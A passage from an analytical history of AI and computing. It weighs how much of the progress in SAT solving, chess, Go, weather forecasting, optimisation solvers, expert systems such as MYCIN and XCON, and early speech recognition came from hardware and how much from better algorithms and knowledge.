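The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to determine whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)" is true when A and C are true and B is false. Checking that answer is quick, but finding one by brute force can mean trying up to 2ⁿ combinations for n variables. In the same time, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more variable, and a computer a million times faster can handle about 20 more.

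Cook and Levin proved that a computer can quickly translate any problem whose answers it can quickly check into a SAT problem. "Quickly" here means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A quick method for SAT would therefore solve all of these problems quickly. Computer scientists call SAT NP-complete for this reason, and they soon found many more NP-complete problems, including versions of the scheduling, packing and route-finding problems that planning programs were supposed to solve. Nobody has found a quick method for any of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though this is unproven.

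Lighthill had based his argument on the disappointing results of particular programs, which an optimist could blame on the programmers. The theory of NP-completeness made the combinatorial explosion look like a property of the problems themselves. It also gave a reason not to wait for better hardware, since a computer that doubles in speed every year can handle only one more SAT variable each year by brute force. However, NP-completeness concerns only the worst cases. It doesn't establish how often they occur in practice, which turned out to matter a great deal.

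### Why the blocks world stayed small

Marvin Minsky's students at MIT dealt with the combinatorial explosion by writing programs for simplified "microworlds." According to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column on the boom, a general-purpose program would have had so many possible sequences of actions to search that the computer would have run out of time and memory, and a microworld kept the number manageable. The most famous microworld was SHRDLU's table of blocks.

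The number of ways to stack blocks grows much faster than the number of blocks. If only the order of the blocks in each pile matters, five distinct blocks have 501 possible arrangements, ten have about 59 million, and 20 have about 3.3 × 10²⁰. A computer that inspects a million arrangements a second would take less than a thousandth of a second for five blocks, about a minute for ten, and about 10 million years for 20.

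A program can avoid searching all those arrangements by putting every block on the table and then building the required piles from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. But a person has to supply that rule about blocks, and it doesn't help a program run a kitchen. Winograd's language program, SHRDLU, had the same limitation. A faster computer would have let it handle a bigger pile, but somebody would still have had to write the subroutine for the next verb. Researchers hoped that his techniques would lead to programs with a general understanding of language, but they did not. Winograd left AI to study software design and how people use computers.

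### Chess up to Deep Blue

Chess is also a small world with fixed rules, but people play it seriously, so a program's strength can be compared with theirs. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) traces the history of computer chess. Alan Turing wrote the first chess procedure for a computer but had to work through it by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes a move to look two moves ahead. A 2017 computer would need less than five milliseconds. In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 could play a full game. Ten years later MacHack became the first program to enter a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four.

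Chess players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to win about three-quarters of the points in their games. When the IBM team behind Deep Blue planned its hardware, it expected each tenfold increase in speed to add 200 Elo points. Deep Blue had 480 specialised chess processors and could examine 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, a typical allowance for one move. That is enough to search 13 or 14 steps ahead if pruning leaves six choices at each step, but fewer than seven steps without pruning. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match.

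Given what programmers knew in 1997, IBM's victory over Kasparov was a win for computing power. But Thompson and colleagues also cite a later experiment, which found that a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer with a 100 MHz processor would have played at Kasparov's level. Better programming could therefore have made IBM's supercomputer unnecessary. The same experimenter found that old programs also play much better on modern machines.

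Slow computers still delayed the discovery of ideas that would have run well on them, as they would have with McCarthy's one-picture vision test. Developers improve a modern chess program by making versions of it play each other in huge numbers of test games and keeping the changes that win. Nobody could have played that many games on the computers of 1994.

Deep Blue never became a product, and IBM declined a rematch with Kasparov. Spending on chess hardware peaked with the Kasparov matches and fell afterwards as people turned to cheaper computers.

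### Five fields and a straight line

Thompson and colleagues estimated how much of the progress in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding (predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence) and oil exploration came from computing power. For each field they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of compute, then calculated R², the fraction of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. R² ranged from 49 percent in Go to 94 percent in three-day weather forecasts, and they concluded that computing power explains between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement.

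Performance rose by a roughly fixed amount for each tenfold increase in compute, so steady progress needed exponential growth in compute. In chess, this is because search depth grows with the logarithm of compute, and rating rises roughly in step with depth. Fitting a power law instead gave exponents between 0.02 and 0.11, which means that doubling compute improved results by between 1 and 8 percent. Progress continued because compute grew by 38 percent a year in chess and 95 percent in Go.

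Computing needs grow more slowly in weather forecasting than in search. A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and doubling its resolution takes about eight times as much calculation. The leading European model went from boxes 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which by this rule takes about 13,000 times as much calculation. Because the calculation grows as the cube of the resolution rather than exponentially, thirty or forty years of faster machines could supply it. The weather service and the oil companies could use a faster computer almost as soon as they bought one, because their programs solved known physical equations and had no tree of choices to search.

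The percentages don't isolate the effect of compute, because compute and performance both rose with time. The calendar year alone accounts for 88 percent of the variation in the logarithm of compute in the chess data and 98 percent in the weather data. Anything else that improved steadily over the same years would fit performance about as well. Forecasters also gained satellites, ocean buoys, radar and better equations, and a line fitted to the number of satellites might statistically account for most of the improvement too.

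Thompson and colleagues recognised the problem and, in an appendix, tested whether larger increases in compute from one observation to the next went with larger increases in performance. Comparing changes removes the shared upward trend, and most of the percentages fall sharply.

| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained, levels (observations) | Variation explained, changes (observations) |
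|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% (31) | 3% (82) |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% (104) | 24% (103) |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | Error falls by 0.33°F | 94% (22) | 37% (21) |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | Error falls by 0.30°F | 73% (18) | 3% (17) |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% (5) | 95% (4) |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% (33) | 18% (27) |

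In the second test, the estimated effect for chess is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and for weather only the effect on the three-day forecast is. Thompson and colleagues point out that the test is severe because it measures immediate benefit, and programmers may take years to make full use of a new machine. This is a fair defence of the idea that compute helped, but it does not justify the original percentages.

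The results for two of the fields rest on very little data. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and found only five with usable figures for compute. In oil exploration they began with four companies, but dropped two that had too few figures and Chevron because its success rate jumped implausibly between 0 and 100 percent. The result for BP, the one company left, holds only after they subtracted a downward trend, since companies find the easy oil first.

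Thompson and colleagues base their claim of cause and effect mainly on experiments within each field. The US weather service, for example, tests a planned upgrade by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours and seeing whether the forecast improves. They also argue that organisations would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that didn't help them. These are good reasons to believe that computing power improves results, but they don't settle how much of the past improvement it caused, because the same organisations were also improving their programs. In their conclusion, they credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it", which is a much broader claim than the percentages suggest.

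Thompson and colleagues' appendix on protein folding includes results from Rosetta@home, a project that runs on volunteers' computers and tested one program with different amounts of compute. On the hardest problems, the kind used for the main estimate, ten times the compute added 0.3 points out of 100 according to the regression table, or 3 percent according to the text. Either figure is less than half of the 6.7 points that Thompson and colleagues found when they compared different programs. Much of the 6.7 must have come from differences between the programs, above all from the two versions of AlphaFold, a neural network made by Google's DeepMind.

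Chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year while their compute grew by 38 percent a year, or 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. If each tenfold increase adds 200 points, the Deep Blue team's figure, compute accounted for about 28 points a year, or three-quarters of the gain. If it adds 93 points, the figure from the comparison of changes, compute accounted for about 13 points a year, or a third. The 88 percent is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

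Go is the hardest case in which to separate the effect of faster machines from that of better methods. The first two moves of a Go game can produce about 130,000 positions, compared with 400 in chess, so a tenfold speed-up lets a full search look only about 0.4 of a move further ahead. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays out many partly random games from each candidate move and spends most of its time on the moves that win most often. Two years later the developers of MoGo ran this method on supercomputers. They had little reason to pay for such machines until they had a method that could use them. AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with, by a very rough count, 7,500 times Deep Blue's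 computing power.

### Old programs on new machines

The direct way to separate the effects of better hardware and better programming is to run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this for SAT solvers, which engineers use to look for faults in chip designs and software.

Until the late 1990s, most complete SAT solvers set one variable at a time, followed the consequences, and backed up when they hit a contradiction. The solvers that replaced them work out which few choices caused each contradiction and add a rule that forbids that combination, so they never try it again elsewhere in the search.

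Fichte and colleagues tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They ran all six on 200 test problems, with a limit of 15 minutes each, on both a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and a server bought in 2019. The table gives the average number of problems each group solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
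| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old machine did somewhat better than old software on the new machine. If a problem counts as solved when any solver in the group solves it, both combinations solved 124 problems. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

The bottom right-hand cell matters more for explaining progress. Newer hardware alone added 27 problems and newer software alone added 41, but the two together added 138. Hardware and software complemented each other, so the percentage credited to each depends on which is counted first. Hardware accounts for 27 of the 138 if it is counted first and 97 if it is counted second.

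Solvers varied widely around these averages. Siege, from 2003, solved 37 problems on the old computer and 93 on the new one. Grasp, from 1996, went from 73 to only 76. Satz, a 1998 solver that Fichte and colleagues ran outside the main contest, went from 7 to 9 despite twenty years of hardware improvements. The advantage of new software also varies. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved only 77 on the old computer, perhaps because its programmers had tuned it closely to modern machines.

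The choice of problems probably favoured the newer solvers. Fichte and colleagues took the problems from a set that others had assembled from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and developers had since used that set to tune their solvers. Problems from 1993 were no use because modern solvers finished almost all of them in under a second.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar comparison for software that firms buy for planning. A linear program is the problem of finding the cheapest mix of quantities that meets a list of constraints, where every cost and constraint is a weighted sum. A mixed-integer program also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, as when a firm either opens a warehouse or doesn't. Linear programs can be solved quickly, but mixed-integer programs are at least as hard as SAT. The solver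 first ignores the whole-number rule. If the answer includes half a warehouse, it branches, trying the problem once with the warehouse and once without, and it abandons any branch that cannot beat the best plan found so far.

To measure the gain from hardware, Koch and colleagues ran old code on both an 870 MHz Pentium III and a modern desktop processor, which was about 20 times faster. To measure the gain from algorithms, they ran the best solvers of about 2001 and of 2020 on the same modern machine. The newer solvers were about 9 times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs. The combined speed-up was therefore about 180 times for linear programs and 1,000 times for mixed-integer programs. Because the two gains multiply, a fair division uses their logarithms, which attributes 58 percent of the speed-up to hardware for linear programs and 43 percent for mixed-integer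 programs.

Those figures cover only problems that the old solvers could finish. On the modern machine, the old solvers failed to solve 149 of the 240 mixed-integer problems in a standard collection within a day. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on those 149. Koch and colleagues declined to convert this into a speed-up because the result depends on how failures are scored. They could get any figure from 37 to 8,125 by changing the time limit and the penalty for failure.

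More time would hardly have helped the old solvers. Only 14 problems in the test took them between two hours and a day, so a computer 12 times faster would have solved only 14 more within two hours. Linear programs were different, as expected from theory. Given enough time and memory, the old solvers finished every one that the new solvers could. According to Koch and colleagues, a new algorithm usually makes a mixed-integer problem solvable first, then hardware and algorithms both make it faster to solve, and once it is easy, only hardware speeds it up further.

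The new solvers do better mainly because they examine fewer branches. On the test problem bell5, an old solver on the Pentium examined 687,056 branches in 411 seconds, while a new solver on the modern machine examined 915 in 0.03 seconds. Some of this advantage exists because developers tune their solvers to the problem collections that Koch and colleagues used. Koch and colleagues also left out problems that the new solvers could not finish in six hours.

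Earlier estimates of software progress are higher, and some deserve more suspicion. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) quotes a speed-up of 780,000 times for mixed-integer solvers between 1991 and 2015, excluding hardware gains. Solvers were improving quickly in the 1990s, but the gap between 780,000 and 50 is so wide that the method of counting probably matters too. Commercial interest is another concern. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reviews a 21-year record in which software for linear programs improved faster than Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. It warns that the head of Gurobi, a solver company, designed the benchmark and did the analysis.

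SAT researchers have since argued over whether their software is still improving. Some prominent specialists said there had been no major breakthrough in almost two decades. In response, Biere (2023), who has written several prize-winning solvers, collected the winners of competitions from 1992 to 2022 in a "SAT Museum" and ran them on identical hardware. On the 2022 competition problems, the most recent winners ranked highest and the solvers from 1992 and 1997 lowest, with the rest mostly in order of age. This supports steady improvement but doesn't refute the critics, since many small gains can add up without a breakthrough.

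Search solvers may also have gained more than most programs from better software. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) summarises a survey by Sherry and Thompson of 113 standard computing problems. Better algorithms had helped at least as much as Moore's law on between 30 and 43 percent of the problems, and had helped very little on around half. The survey measured how running time grows with problem size, so it would miss most of the progress in SAT, where known algorithms still take exponential time in the worst case and the gains came on problems that people wanted to solve.

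Recent hardware suits search less well than 1990s hardware did. Chip makers now add speed mainly by putting more processors side by side, which lets a solver explore more branches at once, but the best algorithms work by leaving fewer branches to explore. Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors (GPUs) in 2020. A GPU works best on solid blocks of numbers, and a solver's tables are almost entirely zeros. That has begun to change for linear programs, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). It puts the total speed-up of mixed-integer solvers since the early 2000s at between a thousand and a million times and credits both algorithms and hardware.

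## Expert systems: why hand-written knowledge did not spread

A program that contains more knowledge about its subject needs to do less searching. Lighthill had noticed that the AI programs that produced useful results, such as DENDRAL, contained a great deal of knowledge about one subject. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford, which had built DENDRAL, turned this into a general method, the expert system. According to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column on the boom, Feigenbaum insisted that a few hundred carefully chosen rules could match the decisions of a good professional. If he was right, such a program would need little computing power, and most of the work would be talking to experts.

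### How people built an expert system

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules, and the inference engine is a general program that applies them. Because the two are separate, one engine can run many sets of rules. Feigenbaum's group took the medical rules out of MYCIN, its program for treating infections, and kept the engine under the name EMYCIN. Companies later sold similar empty engines, called shells, to customers who wanted to add their own rules.

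A knowledge engineer interviewed the experts and wrote the rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, advised engineers to watch experts solve real cases instead of asking them to describe their methods. The engineers would then write down the procedure the expert seemed to use and follow it by hand on a test case, while the expert pointed out what was missing. For Pride, a Xerox program that helped engineers design the paper-moving parts of copiers, the builders wrote a description of more than 20 pages, with over 100 pages of appendices, before they wrote any code.

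Suppose that an interview with a doctor yields this rule, in the style of MYCIN:

> If the infection is meningitis, and the patient has had a headache or other neurological symptoms for at least a week, then there is evidence of strength 0.4 that the cause is tuberculosis.

MYCIN's engine worked backwards from possible conclusions. To find out whether tuberculosis was the cause, it looked up the rules that concluded "tuberculosis" and treated their conditions as new questions. One such rule depended on whether the infection was meningitis and how long the patient's head had hurt. Another rule could identify meningitis from the spinal fluid, but no rule could work out how long the headache had lasted, so the engine prompted the doctor for that. If both conditions held, it recorded evidence of strength 0.4 for tuberculosis. A doctor who wanted to know the reason for a question could type "why"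 to see the rule.

A rule's strength, or certainty factor, is roughly the share of the remaining doubt that it removes. If a rule of strength 0.4 leaves 0.6 of the doubt, a second rule of strength 0.5 removes half of that, and the total becomes 0.7. MYCIN ignored any conclusion with a total of 0.2 or less. Two rules of strength 0.1 give 0.19, so together they could not add a microbe to its list of suspected microbes.

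None of this takes much calculation. MYCIN had about 450 rules and 1,000 further facts in tables, and its engine used an index to find the rules relevant to the current question. DEC's XCON worked forwards instead, starting from the customer's order and applying whichever rules matched until the configuration was complete.

Correction was the last step, and it never really ended. The engineer ran the program on cases with known answers, traced each mistake back through the chain of rules, and asked the expert what to change. Some of the missing rules were so obvious that no expert would think to mention them. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN builders' book on the project, describes adding a rule that male patients are not pregnant, because without it the program asked needless questions about men. McCarthy later told MYCIN, as a trick, that a sample of amniotic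 fluid had come from a man, and the program accepted it.

### Why more rules cost more to keep

Expert systems were supposed to let people add knowledge one rule at a time without changing the rest of the program. This was roughly true of small knowledge bases, but as they grew, the rules began to interfere with one another.

Overlapping evidence is one cause. A high fever and a high white cell count both point to a severe infection, so if a rule for each adds its full strength, the program counts much the same fact twice. An engineer adding a rule therefore had to read the existing rules with similar conditions or conclusions before choosing the new rule's strength. The order of work is another cause. Notes published by the University of Auckland translate an XCON rule that helps decide whether a disc drive can go into a particular cabinet. Its first condition checks that the program's current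 step is to mount options in containers. Anyone who reorganised the steps would have had to check every rule with such a condition.

A knowledge base of 480 rules contains about 115,000 pairs of rules, and one of 6,200 contains about 19 million. Most pairs are unrelated, but somebody has to know which ones are related. MYCIN's builders wrote programs that looked for gaps and conflicts among the rules, but concluded that these checks were not enough and that the best test was to run cases. Experts also disagreed, and sometimes even used different concepts. The team's best solution was to appoint a "czar" to keep the knowledge base consistent. The team called acquiring knowledge the critical bottleneck in building expert systems.

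Rules also went out of date. Bobrow and colleagues describe a Xerox project called Darn, which was meant to help technicians diagnose faults in a disk unit that took up between 30 and 50 percent of the repair group's resources. After three months' work, the project paused for another three. By the time it resumed, Xerox had made Darn's rules useless by replacing the unit with one that had a single, easily swapped circuit board.

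### MYCIN, which no ward ever used

MYCIN recommended antibiotics before the laboratory had identified the microbe. Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested it on meningitis in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. Five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student read a summary of each case and prescribed treatment. With MYCIN's advice and the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions for each case.

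Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not know that a computer had written one of them.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) in which most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases (of 10) in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
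|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50. With only ten cases, that difference is too small to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, but the results do suggest that it was about as good. The specialists accepted only a little over half of one another's prescriptions, because many of the cases had no agreed answer. Yu and colleagues credited MYCIN's result partly to its thoroughness, since it checked for every rare disease that somebody had added. It could use subtle clues such as a week of headaches, the condition in the example rule above.

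The team planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and retired the medical rules in 1978, a year before the evaluation was published. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the builders' own account, partly blames the computer. MYCIN ran only in Interlisp, a version of the Lisp language used in AI laboratories, on machines that hospitals did not own. Nobody wanted to rewrite such a large program for smaller machines.

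The other reasons had little to do with speed. Doctors had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions in a typical MYCIN consultation, and to more as its knowledge grew. Some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building, but the team thought connecting them was too much trouble for a research program. Doctors could not enter an important fact until MYCIN asked for it. Clinicians preferred to telephone a specialist. MYCIN also covered only a few kinds of infection, and the doctors in the teaching hospital where its builders worked either did not need its help or did not want it. The builders had believed that people would adopt any program that solved an important problem well, a belief they later called naive.

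The National Institutes of Health had also stopped supporting MYCIN after three years, and the remaining funders paid for research on AI methods rather than its medical use. The same group later built ONCOCIN, which helped doctors manage cancer treatment. This time they made the screen look like the paper form that doctors already filled in, and Bobrow and colleagues report that the familiar layout helped considerably in winning acceptance.

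### XCON, which paid for itself

XCON was the great commercial success among expert systems. It configured customers' orders for DEC's VAX computers. A typical order involved about 90 components, which had to be complete, compatible and correctly arranged. After three failed attempts to automate the job, DEC turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University in 1978. According to Haigh, the first release had 480 configuration rules. Bobrow and colleagues put the 1980 prototype at roughly 750, perhaps because they counted rules that did not concern configuration.

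By 1986 XCON had about 3,500 rules, and DEC had spent more than 50 person-years on it. About half of the added rules refined what the program already did, and the rest covered new kinds of computer or new tasks, such as laying out cables. Managers almost cancelled the project three times because they had expected it to perform like an expert from the start, and the prototype kept making mistakes. By 1986 XCON was configuring over 97 percent of VAX-11 orders. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives a total of 80,000 orders by that year and an estimated saving of $25 million a year. DEC later claimed more than $40 million a year for XCON and a related system together. These figures come from DEC, which was proud of the system, but customers paid for a machine only after it worked, so quicker and more accurate orders clearly had value.

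Maintenance work grew with the number of rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. The program still did its job well, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language called RIME and began rewriting XCON in it. By 1989 the company had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, a figure Haigh takes from the DEC team's article *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*.

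DEC could easily afford the staff. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total would have been about $6 million, against a claimed saving of $40 million. But the cost of upkeep depends mainly on the number of rules and how fast the subject changes, while the saving depends on how often people use the program. DEC could spread the cost over tens of thousands of orders. A firm with an equally complex problem that came up a few hundred times a year would have needed about as many staff for a small fraction of the benefit. Haigh writes that few companies could sustain the expense, especially when a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages.

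### Cyc and the knowledge that experts leave out

Expert systems typically lacked common sense, as MYCIN did when it accepted absurd information about male patients. Bobrow and colleagues warned builders to avoid any problem that depended mostly on common sense, which they called a "tar pit", and to choose tasks that took an expert an hour or two. Douglas Lenat instead set out to give a program common sense. He started Cyc, named after the encyclopedia, in the early 1980s at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium that American firms had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project.

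Lenat estimated that writing an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge into one enormous network of linked facts would take about 2,000 person-years. He expected Cyc to then know enough to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. Haigh reports that the project had 400 researchers and more than $500 million, but those figures may describe the whole of MCC, because 400 people would have finished 2,000 person-years of work in five years.

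Cyc never became the general learner that Lenat had planned. One reason, according to Haigh, is that a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible. Much everyday knowledge holds only for some purposes. "Birds fly" is good enough for most conversations but wrong about penguins, and each exception needs a rule that must not conflict with the others. In 1994, as MCC fell apart, a private company took over the project, and it still develops and licenses Cyc. Cyc has grown to 30 million rules, nearly 5,000 times as many as XCON had in 1987.

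Cyc does not fit the hardware explanation well, because the project continued while computers became thousands of times faster. But it also shows that large knowledge bases can need a lot of computing power. Gaines (2000) notes in *Knowledge Science and Technology* that drawing conclusions from facts is intractable in the worst case if the language used to state them is even moderately expressive. With enough rules, the combinatorial explosion that they were supposed to control can therefore return.

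### What became of the commercial systems

The consultants Butler Cox (1987) told senior managers that expert systems were "an opportunity for business now". Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, collected detailed information by telephone on an important subset of the systems in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. Most had fallen into disuse between 1987 and 1992, but about a third were still thriving.

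Gill concluded that most of the short-lived systems had not failed technically or missed their economic objectives. The most important causes were managerial. Users did not accept the system, the firm could not keep its developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. Gill's survey is the best evidence on the commercial systems, but it provides little information about projects that never worked, because a system had to be finished and publicised to appear in a catalogue. People explaining why their own program fell out of use may also find it easier to blame management than the program.

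Two of Gill's causes are hard to separate from the technology. Losing a developer does more damage when nobody else knows how the rules fit together, and a handover is harder when the program needs constant change. His findings therefore fit DEC's experience, where the technology worked but needed a permanent staff. They fit the hardware explanation badly, because developers would still have left if the computers had been faster.

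Other counts are higher. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* records 440 systems in use, though it relies on published papers, which seldom report that a firm has stopped using a system. Gaines describes a program at the drug company Eli Lilly that monitored fermentation and saved one specialist 40 hours a month. But *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) described the Hubble program as one of very few rule-based systems ever to enter routine operation. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* reports that British organisations made very little use of the technology, and often only in routine roles.

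The systems that did spread were mostly small. *Expert systems* (Shadbolt, 1989) reports that four of the six best-known early systems never got beyond the prototype stage. It also quotes the Edinburgh researcher Alan Bundy, who was surprised by how many commercially interesting problems could be solved with fewer than 100 rules on a personal computer. A typical example was diagnosing faults in one piece of specialised equipment. One person can understand a rule base that small, so it avoids most of the work of upkeep. Much of this simpler rule-based software survived as "business rules".

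### Strategic Computing and the Lisp machines

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983 came close to testing whether a lack of computing power had held AI back. It relied on better computers to make existing methods for expert systems, language understanding and computer vision work on a large scale, and DARPA funded research on parallel supercomputers and microelectronics to run them. DARPA planned to combine these parts in self-driving military vehicles.

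Speech recognition progressed well. Haigh reports that other projects disappointed, including the vehicle, although DARPA-funded work on Carnegie Mellon's Navlab became an important foundation for later vehicles. DARPA's leaders then moved the money to high-performance computing for numerical problems.

The programme was too short to be a good test. Budget cuts reduced it, and DARPA abandoned its main demonstration after about four years. Moravec estimated that the ordinary computers AI researchers used hardly got faster in that time. The 1990s are more informative because those computers then improved quickly, and vision programs improved with them. References to expert systems in English-language books fell steeply over the same decade, partly because the name changed. But nothing suggests that large hand-written knowledge bases became easier to maintain as computers got faster. Moravec's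 argument therefore fits the history of vision much better than that of expert systems.

The market for special hardware is further evidence of this. Lisp programs ran slowly on ordinary computers, so two companies that came out of MIT, and later others, sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp. Gaines reprints a 1985 forecast that the AI market would reach $4.2 billion by 1990, with "AI computers" the largest part at $1.57 billion. Gill reports that a predicted $4 billion market turned out to be about a tenth of that size.

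Customers preferred to run expert systems on computers they already had. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a newsletter review for people who built expert systems, put Lisp workstations at about 20 percent of the hardware in use for this work. Most of these dated from before 1989, and the review forecast a steady decline in their use. The rest of the hardware consisted of personal computers, Unix workstations, DEC machines and IBM mainframes. Newer versions of Lisp also ran much faster on ordinary hardware. In Britain, a survey by d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins for the government's Alvey programme supported the view that costly workstations had little effect on business, where cheap shells for personal computers dominated.

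Hardware for expert systems became cheaper and easier to obtain in the same years that the industry got into trouble. By the start of 1990, VP-Expert, a shell with a list price of $249, had sold about 60,000 copies, many of them to schools. Cutter judged such tools still too difficult for non-programmers. It was more optimistic about companies that used expert systems, estimating that several hundred large or medium-sized systems and several thousand smaller ones were in use. But Cutter admitted that its method was "less than scientific", and its 1989 forecasts had been too high for every part of the software market it measured.

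### Why relational databases spread instead

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which went on sale at about the same time. A relational database stores a firm's records in tables and lets people ask for what they want ("all unpaid orders from Ohio") without specifying how to find it. Both ideas were ambitious, and people disagreed about whether they were practical. University and industrial laboratories built impressive prototypes, start-ups with academic connections sold the software, and researchers in both fields won Turing Awards. Relational databases became standard for corporate data, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the world's most successful companies. Sellers of expert-system software had no such success, mainly because most customers struggled to develop the skills to use it.

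Databases probably spread more widely than expert systems because firms already had the data to fill them. They had orders, invoices and payrolls, and their clerks kept producing more in the course of their ordinary work. An expert-system shell came without any knowledge in it, so a firm that hoped to automate expertise had to find a willing expert, hire a specialist to interview that expert, and keep both available to update the program as the subject changed.

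Databases and expert systems competed for the same customers in the same decade, so comparing them holds the speed of computers roughly constant. Slow computers therefore cannot easily explain why databases spread and expert systems did not. This is only one pair of products, though, and they differed in other ways. For example, a database had a use in nearly every department, while each expert system did one job.

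### What a defender of the hardware explanation can reply

Slow or expensive computers did hold back several of these systems. Hospitals could not run MYCIN on the computers they owned. XCON's original rule language, written in Lisp, was too slow for production, so DEC rewrote it in Bliss. The oil-services company Schlumberger built a program to interpret borehole measurements, but its first version was so slow that it held up the specialists it was meant to help. Bobrow and colleagues also thought that programs that reasoned from a subject's basic principles, which might have needed fewer special-purpose rules, were too slow for large applications on the computers of 1986.

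These replies explain some delays, but each obstacle had a fairly quick remedy. DEC solved its problem by changing the programming language, and Schlumberger by moving to a personal workstation with a fast display. By the mid-1980s smaller, cheaper machines could run Interlisp, but MYCIN's builders still listed the program's narrow coverage and awkward questioning among the reasons it was not worth using.

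More computing power might have made expert systems somewhat less awkward to use. MYCIN's builders wanted doctors to be able to speak to the program, and wanted it to fetch laboratory results by itself. PUFF, a lung-function program built on MYCIN's engine, already took its data straight from the instruments. But connecting hospital computers depended mostly on cables, agreements and money, and speech recognition had its own difficulties.

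A bolder reply is that people wrote rules by hand only because computers were too slow to learn them from examples, so the shortage of knowledge engineers was really a shortage of computing power. This is partly right. MYCIN's builders considered letting a program find its own medical rules but did not have the resources to try, and they noted that when several rules combine to produce a wrong answer, it is difficult to tell which one is at fault. However, learning would also have needed thousands of machine-readable patient records. Accepting this reply also means giving up DARPA's claim that the existing methods were ready, because the argument is now that faster computers would have made a different method possible, one that speech researchers were already trying.

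## Speech recognition: a method that waited for cheap computers

Speech researchers in the 1970s tried both hand-written knowledge and learning from examples. Learning from examples was more accurate almost from the start, but it took more than twenty years to reach people at home. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) say that the basic algorithms "have not changed substantially in 40 years", while the computing power available for training grew about a millionfold. They had built many of the systems, so they knew the early machines' limits first-hand. If they are right about the algorithms, speech recognition is the best early case for explaining the later change by computing power.

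### Two models and a search

Let A stand for a recorded sound and W for a possible sentence. The program should choose the sentence with the highest P(W|A), the probability of the words given the sound. Nobody can estimate that directly, because almost every recording is new. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, turns it into P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A). Since P(A) is the same for every candidate sentence, the program can ignore it and choose the W that maximises

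P(A|W) × P(W)

*The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) describes how Jelinek's group at IBM arrived at this formula. He and his colleague Lalit Bahl had written their theses on information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. They treated the speaker as sending words down a noisy line and the program as working out what had been sent.

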